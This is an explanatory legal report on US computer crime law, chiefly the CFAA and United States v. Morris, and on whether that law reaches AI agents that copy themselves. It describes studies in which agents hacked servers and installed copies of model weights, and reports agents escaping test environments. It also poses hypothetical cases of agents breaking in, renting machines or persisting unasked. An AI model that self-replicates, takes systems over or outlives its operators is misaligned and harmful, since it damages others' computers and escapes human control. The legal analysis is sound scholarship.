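# Computer crime law on self-propagating code, and whether it reaches AI systems that copy themselves

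## Worms, self-copying AI and the parts of a computer crime

Computer crime law forbids people to enter other people's computers without permission, or to damage the data and programs on them. In the United States the main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which grew out of a law that Congress passed in 1984. Prosecutors soon used it against people who released worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network without a user having to run each copy. An early defendant was Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student whose worm crashed machines at universities and military sites around the country in November 1988. In his case and in the worm prosecutions since, the government has been able to identify a person who released the code with a guilty state of mind.

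AI systems can now copy themselves this way too. A language model, the sort of AI behind a chatbot, can operate a computer by issuing commands, and some models can break into a second machine, install a copy of themselves and start it running. Sometimes a person orders this. The harder case is AI-initiated replication, in which an AI system copies itself to another machine without a person telling it to. Whether statutes written for human intruders cover that case depends on what the copying involves and on the parts that make up a crime.

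### Worms and viruses

The usual definitions of worms and viruses come from the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, who proposed them in 1989. According to his restatement in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), a worm can run independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is a piece of code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a memo to the internet's engineers, draws the same distinction. The Second Circuit's federal appeals decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991) draws much the same one in a footnote.

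The word "worm" is short for tapeworm and comes from a 1975 novel by John Brunner. In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox PARC, a laboratory in California, borrowed the idea and built worms that did useful work across a set of cooperating machines. Self-copying is therefore not criminal in itself. Morris ended up in court because of where his worm went and what happened to the machines there. Most of that harm came from the copying. Spafford recounts that repeated infections loaded computers with running processes until some of them failed.

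Definitions of a worm differ over programs that need a person's help to spread. ILOVEYOU, which spread in May 2000, needed a person to run it on each machine, and Spafford puts it nearer to a Trojan horse, a program that poses as something harmless. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, count a program as a worm if the attacker doesn't have to compromise each system separately, even where victims help it spread by opening attachments. The distinction matters little to a prosecutor, because the wording of one CFAA offence covers both worms and viruses. That offence, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, the official text, applies to anyone who knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally does unauthorised damage.

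### What it takes to copy an AI system

The 1988 worm first sent 99 lines of code to a new machine, and that code then fetched the rest. An AI system is much larger. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents copy three things. The first was the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model. The second was the inference runtime, the software that loads the weights and produces the model's answers. The third was the agent harness, which passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Without the harness, the model could only produce text.

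The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one model in the study, came to about 119 gigabytes. Running it took two H100s, specialised processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models that also copied themselves ran on a single older processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. An agent found a flaw in a website on the target machine, used it to get a password, logged in and took full control. It then checked the processors and disk space, moved the weights across, installed the runtime and sent the new copy a test question. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can both reach and break into.

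The word "copy" doesn't quite fit some of what happened in these experiments. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different AI system, Qwen, an open-weight model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, instead of sending them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A copy made this way takes only the use of the machine it is installed on.

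Copying without supervision is also different from copying without instruction, a distinction the technical literature tends to overlook. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". The Palisade runs with Qwen easily meet that definition, since nobody intervened once a run had begun. But every run started from a prompt that told the agent to break in and replicate. That may hardly matter to an engineer who has to contain the agent, but it matters a great deal to a criminal lawyer, because someone wrote that instruction.

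The same applies to worms that contain an AI. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over and uses them to devise a new attack for each target. Patching one known flaw, the traditional remedy, would not stop it. The worm is less novel legally than technically, at least when a person releases it.

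### How a crime is built

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, starts from two requirements that nearly every crime has: a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea and this report calls the mental element. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, gives a finer breakdown. The Code is not itself law and does not govern a federal statute like the CFAA, but it did supply the vocabulary. England (2023), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reports that the Code has influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty states and that more than 2,600 federal cases had mentioned it by April 2022.

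Under the Code, an offence has up to three kinds of external part: conduct, the circumstances around it, and a result. Suppose a statute punishes anyone who enters a computer without permission and thereby destroys data. Entering is the conduct, the lack of permission is a circumstance, and the destroyed data is the result. The word "thereby" adds a fourth requirement, that the entry caused the destruction, which the prosecution would have trouble proving if the disk was going to fail that night anyway. The defendant must also be a person, which under the Code includes corporations where relevant, and liability must rest on a voluntary act or a failure to act. A failure to act counts only if the offence expressly covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act.

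The next part of the crime is the mental element, which the Code divides into ranked levels. When a technician runs a program on a network and a hospital's booking server goes down, the level depends on the technician's state of mind.

If the technician ran the program to bring the server down, they acted with purpose, because that result was their "conscious object". American statutes more often use the word "intentionally", which means the same thing under the Code.

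Suppose instead that the technician only wanted to copy some files, but ran the program aware that it was practically certain to crash the server. The technician then caused the crash knowingly, even without wanting to.

Recklessness requires less certainty. The Code defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. For example, the technician has read that the program sometimes crashes old servers, knows that this one is old, and runs it during clinic hours to get home early.

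A negligent person should have been aware of a risk but was not. An example is a technician who never thought about a crash because they hadn't opened the manual, which warned of one on its first page. The Code again requires a gross departure, this time from the care a reasonable person would take, so an ordinary slip is not enough for a crime.

In the last case, the technician read and tested everything, and the server crashed through a fault that nobody could have found. Only strict liability, which is responsibility for a result without proof of any guilty state of mind, would cover the technician. An example is a rule that fines anyone whose program takes a hospital server offline, however careful they were. The Code calls this absolute liability and limits it to violations, which carry fines or other civil penalties and do not count as crimes, and to offences outside the Code where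 the legislature plainly intended it. England notes that even then, a conviction is graded as a violation.

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so someone who crashed the server on purpose also meets a requirement of recklessness. Where a statute doesn't specify a mental state for some part of the offence, the Code requires at least recklessness. A person "knows" a fact if aware of a high probability that it exists, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. This rule makes it harder to claim ignorance after choosing not to look.

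### Which part the mental element attaches to

Statutes rarely specify a mental state for each part of an offence. A hypothetical statute might punish whoever "intentionally enters a computer without permission and causes damage". Suppose a student enters a university computer without permission, intending only to look around, but a bug in her program destroys a week of data. If "intentionally" applies only to the entry, she is guilty. If it also applies to the damage, she is not guilty of this offence, though she may be guilty of a lesser one. The lack of permission raises the same problem. If she honestly believed that her account gave her access, she entered deliberately but did not know she lacked permission.

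The Code has a default for such sentences: one stated mental element covers every material part of the offence unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. England illustrates it with arson. If the crime is knowingly damaging another's building by starting a fire, a man who burns down what he believes is his own barn has not committed it, because he didn't know that it belonged to someone else. In burglary, by contrast, the burglar must have the purpose of committing a crime inside, but recklessness is enough for the aggravating facts that the building was a dwelling and that it was night. England thinks the default is badly drafted, and finds that state courts have often exploited its weaknesses to impose strict liability on parts of serious crimes. A statute's grammar alone therefore doesn't settle which parts of the offence the mental element covers.

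Morris's appeal was largely about this point, and the next section covers the argument. The CFAA's current text, on govinfo, addresses it by defining three offences with different combinations of act and mental state. The first is knowingly transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage. The second is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage. The third requires the same intentional access, but then only that damage and loss result, with no mental state specified for either. "Damage" covers anything that leaves data, software or a computer system less intact or less available than before. The same crash can therefore fall under any of the three offences, or none, depending on the defendant's mental state about each part.

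### Four cases

Later sections test the law on four standing cases.

1. A man instructs an AI agent to break into servers, install a copy of itself on each one and pass the same instruction to every copy. The agent does so. By morning there are copies on forty machines whose owners never heard of him.
2. A company runs an AI agent to test its own software. Over a weekend the agent finds a flaw in another firm's server, breaks in and sets up a working copy of itself there. Nobody at the company asked for the break-in or for the copy.
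3. A company gives an AI agent an account with a cloud provider, a budget and a long task. The agent rents a second machine through that account, copies itself onto it and carries on working from both. It has broken into nothing, and nobody told it to make a copy.
4. Copies like those in Cases 2 and 3 are still running after the company has shut down the original and gone out of business. Some sit on hijacked servers, others on machines that a prepaid account keeps going. No one operates them, and perhaps no one knows where they all are.

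Case 1 is close to what Air and colleagues did with their own machines in a laboratory. Case 2 is now plausible because AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems in 2026.

*It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?*, a 1994 law review survey, stated without argument that humans develop malicious software and that it is "not a work of nature". That was a safe premise for worms, because someone wrote the code to spread and someone released it, even if it then spread further than they wanted. Case 1 still involves such a person. In Cases 2 to 4, people decided to train the model, connect it to a network, give it money or passwords, and leave it alone over a weekend, but none of them decided that it should copy itself. The question is whether any of those decisions, together with what the person who made it knew or ignored at the time, can supply the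 act and the mental element that a computer crime requires.

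## United States v. Morris: guilt for a worm that spread further than its author meant

Robert Morris had just begun a doctorate at Cornell when he started writing his worm in October 1988. He had been discussing the security of computer networks, and whether he could get past it, with fellow students, and he wanted to show how weak it was. According to the Second Circuit, he meant the worm to spread to many machines unnoticed and to use too little computing time to disrupt anyone's work. The courts therefore had to judge a man who had deliberately released a self-copying program but had not intended the crashes it caused.

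### How the worm spread

The worm had four ways of breaking into a machine. One used Sendmail, the program that passed email between computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that Sendmail had a debugging option, which many sites left on, that let a sender replace the recipient's address with commands that the receiving machine would run. Another used the finger daemon, a background program that answered queries about a machine's users. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each query but never checked the query's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote memory so that the machine ran the worm's instructions.

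The other two routes needed no programming error. Users could list "trusted hosts", machines from which they could log in without a password, and the worm searched for these lists and used them. It also guessed passwords, trying the account name forwards and backwards, the user's first and last names, 432 words it carried, and finally the dictionary stored on the machine. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

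Morris wanted to avoid putting several copies of the worm on one machine, because they would slow the machine down, make the worm easier to spot and eventually cause a crash. So he had the worm check for an existing copy and install itself only if the reply was no. But an administrator could block the worm with a program that always replied yes, so Morris had it copy itself one time in seven even when the reply was yes. Machines were usually shut down every week or two, which would stop any copies running on them, and Morris expected this to keep copies from accumulating.

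The effect of the one-in-seven rule depended on how often the worm tried the same machine, which Morris badly underestimated. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 a.m. At one in seven, 225 checks would leave about 32 extra copies on a machine that already had one. Each extra copy would then look for targets of its own, so the number of checks rose with the number of copies.

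Spafford's chronology records the worm's effect on load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run. On a gateway machine, the load average normally stayed below 10 outside working hours. At the University of Utah it reached 100 within about an hour of the infection. Princeton's main machine reached 68 and crashed.

Programmers who took the worm apart describe the mistake slightly differently from the court. In Spafford's account, one copy in seven became "immortal" and never looked for other copies. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found further faults in the check for other copies. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, only one could set itself up to answer later checks, and the rest kept running. On a slow machine the check could time out. Even a copy that was set to quit first finished collecting its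 targets and trying the obvious passwords. Morris's ratio was a bad guess, and bugs made the problem worse. The legal problem is the same on either account, because he got far more copies than he had planned for.

### The warning and the damage

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, so that it would not appear to come from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 the next morning Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a network mailing list with brief instructions for stopping the worm, but it did almost no good. Eichin and Rochlis found that the copy that reached MIT had sat on one relay machine for 20 hours, probably because that machine was offline for most of the crisis, and had then taken another six hours to arrive. Many sites had also shut off their mail to keep the worm out, so they could not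 receive the instructions.

The warning supports Morris's claim that he never wanted the crashes, and so does Spafford's finding that nothing in the code was written to destroy data. But the worm had no way to stop its own spread, so once Morris had released it, he could do little except tell other people how to kill it.

Estimates of how many machines the worm infected differ. GAO (1989), the audit office of Congress, reported up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 on the network. Spafford put it at less than 5 per cent, which would be about 3,000 at most. The court gave no total, but it recorded that the estimated cost of dealing with the worm at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000. Some of the sites were medical research facilities.

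How much blame Morris deserved for this depends on what he was thinking. Meredith (1989) reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* that a Cornell commission found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, though Morris had declined an interview on his lawyer's advice. The commission also suggested that he may have been absorbed in his creation without considering its purpose or possible effects. Under the Model Penal Code, the first is recklessness and the second is at most negligence. The check for existing copies points towards recklessness, since Morris wrote it because he knew that too many copies would crash a machine. But he may have believed that the check had dealt with the danger. The prosecution never had to settle this question because of how the courts read the statute.

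### The charge

Before Morris was prosecuted, it was unclear whether the CFAA covered worms. In June 1989 GAO told Congress that no federal law dealt specifically with such programs and that the 1986 version of the Act was "untried" against them. The Act didn't define "access", and GAO doubted that a program arriving by electronic mail, normally a permitted way in, would count as unauthorised access, or that merely slowing a computer down would count as preventing its authorised use. Two bills aimed at viruses were before Congress at the time, but prosecutors used the existing Act.

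Prosecutors charged Morris under section 1030(a)(5)(A), as Congress had worded it in 1986. It applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and, by doing so, alters, damages or destroys information in such a computer or prevents its authorised use. The resulting losses had to total at least $1,000 within a year. A "Federal interest computer" could be a government or bank machine, or one of several computers used in an offence across state lines, so a worm on a national network could easily reach some.

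A jury convicted Morris of an offence that carried up to five years in prison. In a judgment dated 16 May 1990, Judge Howard Munson instead sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision.

Morris appealed, and three judges heard the case that December. Judge Newman wrote their opinion, *U.S. v. Morris* (1991). Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage, and that he had not accessed the machines "without authorization" in the statute's sense.

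### Whether he had to intend the damage

The word "intentionally" appears once in the provision, directly before "accesses". Both sides agreed that Morris had to intend the access. He argued that the word also applied to the phrase about damage, which would have required the government to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers and thereby cause a loss. This reading would have given him a strong defence because he had tried to avoid that outcome.

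The government relied on the comma after "without authorization", which separates the access phrase from the damage phrase. It argued that the comma made the text so clear that the judges need not look further. Newman disagreed, because courts don't treat punctuation as decisive and because the Supreme Court had applied a mental-state requirement to later words in a sentence in *Liparota v. United States*, a 1985 case about food stamps. The grammar allowed either reading, so the judges turned to the provision's history.

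The judges found their main evidence in the 1984 version of the statute, which punished someone who "knowingly accesses" a computer without authorization and who, by that conduct, "knowingly uses, modifies, destroys, or discloses" information or prevents use of the computer. "Knowingly" appeared in both the access phrase and the damage phrase. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" before the access phrase and put no mental-state word before the damage phrase. The government argued that Congress had deliberately traded one requirement for the other, so that prosecutors would have to prove a more demanding mental state about the access and none about the damage.

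Morris replied that other parts of the Act stated a mental element twice because they used two different ones. The offence of obtaining defence secrets, for example, required that the person knowingly accessed a computer and had intent or reason to believe that the secrets would be used to injure the United States. Where a single mental element covered the whole offence, he argued, the drafters needed to write it only once.

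Newman called this explanation plausible, but the 1984 version of the offence rules it out. Its drafters used "knowingly" twice so that one mental element would cover both access and damage. When they rewrote the offence two years later, they did not repeat the mental element.

The reason for the change supported the same conclusion. The Senate Judiciary Committee was worried about people who accidentally access someone else's files, especially people who have permission to use the computer. It wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and thought "intentionally" would do this better than "knowingly". Its concern was about how people get in and had little to do with what happens afterwards.

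Morris's best support came from the same committee reports. The Senate committee had described the offence as one for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data. The House committee had said it included an "intentional" standard and called the offence a "malicious damage" felony, a label one of its members also used in the floor debate. Newman dismissed this as "isolated language" and held that "intentionally" applied only to the access.

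That is a weak answer to the House report, which connects the mental element to the damage very directly. But the judges had the stronger argument on the statute's wording, and Congress enacted that wording, not the reports. The case would have been even closer under the Model Penal Code's default rule, which didn't bind these judges, because it is debatable whether dropping one adverb makes a contrary purpose plain.

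The government had to prove that Morris intentionally accessed computers without authorization and that damage and loss followed, but it didn't need to show that he had been reckless or even negligent about the damage and loss. Someone who broke into a laboratory's computer only to leave a joke on the screen would have committed the same felony if the joke accidentally crashed the machine and caused $1,000 in losses. The evidence about the one-in-seven rule, the bugs and the late-night warning was no defence, though it could affect Morris's sentence.

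### Whether he had only exceeded his access

The CFAA distinguishes access "without authorization" from access that "exceeds authorized access". The second phrase covers a person who is allowed onto a computer and uses that access to obtain or alter information they aren't entitled to, such as a clerk who logs in properly and then changes her own salary. The provision used against Morris punished only access without authorization. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and because these were on the internet, he could use them to send mail to other machines and look up their users. He argued that he had, at worst, exceeded his authorized access.

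He could again quote the Senate committee, which had said the offence would be "aimed at 'outsiders'", meaning people with no permission to use any federal interest computer. Newman answered that an offence aimed mainly at one group may still cover others. In the same committee's example, a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI could be prosecuted, despite being an insider at Labor. An account at Harvard likewise gave Morris no permission to enter a computer at NASA.

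Morris also damaged his own case by suggesting that he was guilty of a different offence, the misdemeanour of trespassing in government computers. That offence also required access without authorization, so he conceded the point he was disputing.

Morris was allowed to send mail and finger queries to the machines he attacked, so the judges still had to explain why his access was unauthorised. They answered that he had not used either program "in any way related to their intended function". Instead of sending mail or looking up users, he used holes in both programs to get into the computers running them. This reasoning also partly answered GAO's doubt about programs that arrive by mail, because being allowed to send mail to a machine doesn't authorise anyone to take it over.

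Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, named this reasoning the "intended function" test and traced it to the social norms of computer users. People who run a mail server implicitly permit strangers to deliver mail to it, but not to exploit a flaw in the mail software and run commands. Kerr thinks the test is objective, in that it depends on how the program and its documentation describe its function, not on what a particular designer intended. The test can therefore be applied to a program like Sendmail, which has no single designer.

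The test fits the worm's other two routes less well. A login program is meant to admit anyone who enters the right password, and a trusted-host list lets people in without one, so in a narrow sense the worm used both as intended. But the conviction didn't depend on the test alone. Munson had already pointed out that Morris designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account and no authority, "express or implied", to release it, and that it got into some of them by guessing other people's passwords. Even if Morris had only exceeded his access when he first put the worm on the network, the copies went on to machines where he had no access at all. This ground is more useful for worms because a court doesn't have to work out what each piece of software was for.

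Morris had also wanted the trial judge to explain to the jury what "authorization" meant. The appeals judges thought this unnecessary because they considered it an ordinary word with no technical or ambiguous meaning. Kerr's later essay, *Norms of Computer Trespass*, describes courts as deeply divided over the word and quotes a 2001 decision in which another federal appeals court called its meaning "elusive". The essay proposes treating access as unauthorized when the owner required users to prove who they were and someone got in who was neither the verified user nor that user's agent. Password guessing, which the intended function test handles worst, is one of the easiest cases under this approach.

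### Sablan and the constitutional objection

The Supreme Court declined to hear Morris's case, so the ruling bound only the federal courts in the Second Circuit's region. Five years later the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states and Guam, had to interpret the same sentence of the statute in a case that didn't involve a worm. A bank in Guam had recently fired Bernadette Sablan for getting around its security procedures. Early one morning in August 1992, she entered the closed bank through an unlocked loading dock, let herself into her old workplace with a key she had kept, and logged into the mainframe with an old password. She said she only opened some files and logged off, while the government said she changed and deleted files. Either way, several of the bank's files were badly damaged.

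Sablan pleaded guilty on condition that she could appeal on the mental element of the offense. In *United States v. Sablan*, Chief Judge Hug (1996) agreed that the statute's wording was ambiguous and that "intentionally" could grammatically apply to the damage. But he adopted the reasoning in *Morris* and held that the government did not have to prove that she meant to damage anything.

She also raised a constitutional objection. In *United States v. X-Citement Video*, a 1994 child pornography case, the Supreme Court had said that a criminal statute with no mental element would raise serious constitutional doubts, and that courts should presume a mental element for each part of an offence that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal. Sablan argued that damage was such a part. Hug answered that nobody convicted under this provision is otherwise innocent, because the government must always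 prove that the defendant meant to enter a computer without authorization, which is already wrongful.

This makes explicit what was implicit in *Morris*, that the intentional break-in is what justifies holding a person responsible for damage they never intended. Without an intentional break-in, Hug's answer no longer works, because the statute would then punish people for the results of conduct that might be entirely innocent.

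### Intended break-ins, unintended harm

There was little doubt that Morris intended to break in. Spafford thought it unlikely that the worm had started by accident, partly because starting it took a complicated string of command-line arguments. Eichin and Rochlis report that an analyst who went through Cornell's mail logs found tests of the Sendmail attack from 19 October onwards, two weeks before the release. Morris didn't pick each machine or know which ones the worm would reach, but the judges didn't require that. It was enough that he had built the worm to get into computers where he had no account and had then released it.

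Morris based his appeal on authorization and intent, and he accepted the government's theory that he had caused the worm to access many computers. The court therefore didn't have to decide a question Kerr raises, which is whether Morris committed a single act of access when he logged on and sent the worm, or a further one each time it replicated. It also didn't have to explain when a program's entry into a computer counts as entry by the person who wrote it. Few people would object to treating a worm's entry as its author's when the worm did roughly what its author had designed it to do.

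The court also did not have to define "access", because the worm had got into thousands of machines. At others it failed, and logs at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 unsuccessful attempts over 12 hours. Kerr found that state courts disagreed on whether attempts like these count as access. In 1996 the Kansas Supreme Court held that a man who had repeatedly dialled a telephone company's computer and reached its password prompt had not accessed it, because there was no evidence that he got any further. The Washington Supreme Court had held in 1993 that repeatedly dialling in and trying random codes was enough.

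Congress rewrote the provision in 1994, and the current text treats damage differently depending on the defendant's state of mind. But *Morris* is still a guide to which defences are open to someone who releases a worm. Under the 1986 wording, it was no defence that Morris never meant the worm to crash anything. He also couldn't claim that he never meant it to enter other people's computers, because he did mean it to. A company whose AI agent broke into them unasked might be able to make that claim.

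## The US offences today and the worm prosecutions since Morris

Congress has rewritten the provision four times since Morris was prosecuted under it. Someone who released the same worm today could face anything from a one-year misdemeanour to a ten-year felony, depending largely on what they intended or knew about the damage.

### How Congress rewrote the damage offence

In April 1990, a month before Morris's sentencing, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that dropped the requirement of unauthorised access and based liability on the sender's state of mind. Sending code with intent to cause harm would be a felony, with up to five years in prison, and sending it with reckless disregard for the harm would be a misdemeanour, with up to one year. On Morris's own account of his intentions, he could have committed only the misdemeanour. The bill's text and a summary from Leahy's office appear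 in CuD's *Proposed changees in Computer Abuse Act (S.2476)* (1990), an issue of the electronic newsletter Computer Underground Digest.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, criticised the existing law in an October 1991 editorial, *Amendments Would Undo Damage of Morris Decision*. Congress adopted Leahy's approach in the Violent Crime Control and Law Enforcement Act of 1994. The felony now required a person to transmit a program intending it to cause damage or to deny someone the use of a computer. The misdemeanour required reckless disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", a phrase also used in the Model Penal Code.

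This fixed a gap. The 1986 offence applied only to people without permission to use the computer, so the Justice Department had turned down cases against employees who deliberately planted destructive code at work. But the new text no longer covered break-ins that caused damage by accident, however costly the damage. Bernadette Sablan, who said she had only opened some of the bank's files and logged off, would have had a good defence under it. Yet an office worker who copied a file from a floppy disk without scanning it for viruses was arguably reckless, and so at risk of prosecution.

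In 1996 Congress combined the two approaches. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) explains that insiders, who have permission to use a computer, are liable only for damage they intend. Outsiders who break in are liable for all the damage they cause, with lower penalties for accidental damage. The committee reasoned that "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal", essentially the answer Judge Hug gave Sablan the same year. The committee feared that any other rule would invite hackers to break in, knowing they would commit no crime unless they damaged something intentionally or recklessly.

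The committee also mentioned worms by name. The 1994 text covered only computers used in interstate communications, so releasing a worm on the internal network of a government agency or a bank was generally not a federal offence. The 1996 amendment extended the law to those computers. After that, Congress did not change the combinations of act and mental state. Its 2001 and 2008 amendments mainly concerned how much harm a prosecutor must prove.

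### The three damage offences and the one that needs no damage

The table lists the current offences from the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It includes section 1030(a)(2)(C), which protects information and does not require damage.

| Offence | Act | Mental state for the act | Result | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" | Knowingly | "damage without authorization, to a protected computer" | Intentionally |
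| (a)(5)(B) | "accesses a protected computer without authorization" | Intentionally | "damage" | Recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | The same access as in (B) | Intentionally | "damage and loss" | None stated |
| (a)(2)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access | Intentionally | Obtains "information from any protected computer" | None stated |

Releasing a worm fits best under (A). The Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), a manual for federal prosecutors, says transmission should be easy to prove in an ordinary worm case. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone accessed the victim's computer, so (A) also covers knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic. "Without authorization" describes the damage here, not the entry, so an employee with a valid password can commit this offence.

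Courts have read "transmission" broadly. In *United States v. Sullivan*, a 2002 appeal, an employee had hidden malicious code in a program he wrote for his employer's network. Four months later the code activated and made several hundred handheld computers unusable by causing them to download more code. The court held that he had knowingly caused a transmission, though he had not sent anything directly to those devices. In a civil case against Toshiba, a judge treated even the sale of computers with faulty software as a transmission. Congress later barred civil suits under the CFAA for negligently designed software. That bar doesn't apply to prosecutions, but a company that merely shipped a bug would lack the intent to cause damage that (A) requires.

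Offences (B) and (C) apply only to people who break in, not to those who exceed the access they have. Morris's prosecution did not depend on whether he consciously ignored the risk of crashing machines, but his liability under these provisions would. If he did ignore it, he would be guilty of (B), which is a felony when the damage is widespread. If he thought his check for existing copies had dealt with the risk, he would be guilty only of (C), a misdemeanour for a first offender.

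(C) imposes strict liability for the damage, but only on someone who has intentionally broken in. Congress put no mental state before "causes damage and loss", so an intruder who took every precaution against harming the machine would still be guilty. The Department of Justice calls (C) a negligence offence in its manual's table of penalties. Elsewhere in the manual, it describes the offence as covering damage done "accidentally or negligently", as the Senate Judiciary Committee did in 1996. The second description fits the wording better because it includes accidental damage.

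Damage matters even less under (a)(2). The committee explained that "obtaining information" includes merely reading it. Morris's worm read the lists of trusted hosts and the password files on the machines it entered, so it would probably have violated (a)(2) even if every machine had kept running normally. A first offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony, with up to five years in prison, if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain or to further another crime or a civil wrong, or if the information obtained was worth more than $5,000.

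A separate fraud offence, (a)(4), requires an intent to defraud. It can cover theft of computing time, but only if the time is worth more than $5,000 in a year. Congress added this threshold in 1996 after hackers had used Cray supercomputers to crack passwords. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give for two H100 processors, stolen time on the pair would take 26 to 42 days to reach $5,000.

All the access offences leave open whether "intentionally" also applies to the lack of permission. Kerr reads most unauthorised access statutes as requiring knowledge of both the access and the lack of authorization. In 2003 he found that defendants had challenged the mental element almost exclusively in damage cases, as Morris and Sablan did, so courts had seldom examined whether it covers the lack of permission. The Department of Justice now avoids much of the problem through its charging policy.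 Its prosecutors will not charge a defendant with access without authorization unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The Department can change this policy without Congress.

### Protected computers, damage and loss

The term "protected computer" covers computers that the federal government or a financial institution uses, and any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", regardless of how secure it is. Several courts have held that an internet connection is enough. In 2001 Congress added machines outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication, and in 2008 it added "or affecting" to cover computers kept off the internet, such as the control computers of some state-run utilities. It would be hard to find a networked computer in the United States that doesn't qualify.

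The definition of damage is nearly as broad, covering "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or systems. The Department of Justice gives the example of installing a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, which counts as damage because it changes how the computer is instructed to operate. Using up a machine's computing power also counts, even if every file is intact. A worm that only copied itself and tied up the processor would therefore cause damage under the statute.

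An intrusion that alters nothing is harder to classify under (C), which requires both damage and loss. In one of the manual's examples, someone enters a community college's network and apparently looks at a database of students' addresses and social security numbers. Staff spend about $7,500 worth of working time investigating and fixing the security holes, but find nothing altered. The college has suffered a loss, but it is less clear that it has suffered damage. Some judges in civil cases have held that copying private data impairs its "integrity", and so damages it. The Department advises prosecutors to be cautious with this theory, which it says no court has applied in a criminal case. Prosecutors don't need the theory for the college intruder, because (a)(2) covers him.

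"Loss" means the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by the interruption of service. It includes an administrator's wages for time spent restoring backups, but not costs the victim incurs mainly to help the police or prosecutors.

### When the offence becomes a felony

Under (A) and (B), the offence becomes a felony if it causes any one of six harms:

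- at least $5,000 of loss within a year;
- an actual or potential effect on someone's medical care;
- physical injury;
- a threat to public health or safety;
- damage to a computer used by or for the federal government in the administration of justice, national defence or national security;
- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

A first offence then carries up to ten years under (A) and up to five under (B). Without one of these harms, both carry up to one year.

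A worm may do a little harm to each of a very large number of people, and courts used to struggle with whether they could add those losses together to meet the loss threshold. In 2001 Congress allowed prosecutors to combine losses from a "related course of conduct" across many computers. The Department of Justice gives the example of a worm that causes $1 of loss on each of 5,000 machines.

Congress added the ten-computer threshold in 2008, and it suits worms even better. Prosecutors can now prove damage to ten machines instead of putting a price on the harm, which is difficult when the victims are thousands of strangers who may never have noticed anything. The amendment also made it a misdemeanour to cause damage without any of the listed harms, which had previously been no offence under this provision.

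The 2001 amendment also removed a possible defence. Since 1996 the $5,000 figure had been part of the definition of damage, so a defendant accused of intentionally causing "damage" could argue that he had to have intended at least $5,000 worth of it. Congress moved the threshold out of the definition, so the government now has to prove that the defendant intended some impairment, but not that he intended, or even thought about, the harm that makes the crime a felony.

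The damage must still be "a result of" the transmission or the break-in. The statute doesn't explicitly require losses to be foreseeable, but in *United States v. Middleton*, a Ninth Circuit case from 2000, the trial judge had told the jury to count only losses that were a "natural and foreseeable result" of the damage. The Department suggests that prosecutors meet this standard where they can, but it takes a broad view of what would qualify. If an intruder shuts down the power to a few city blocks, the traffic lights fail and two cars collide, it thinks a driver's neck injury would count.

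Congress did specify a mental state for the gravest results. Someone who commits (A) and knowingly or recklessly causes death, or attempts to cause it, can receive a life sentence. The maximum for serious bodily injury is 20 years. Prosecutors could seek these penalties against someone who aims a destructive worm at hospitals, but only if they can prove that the person was at least reckless about the deaths or injuries.

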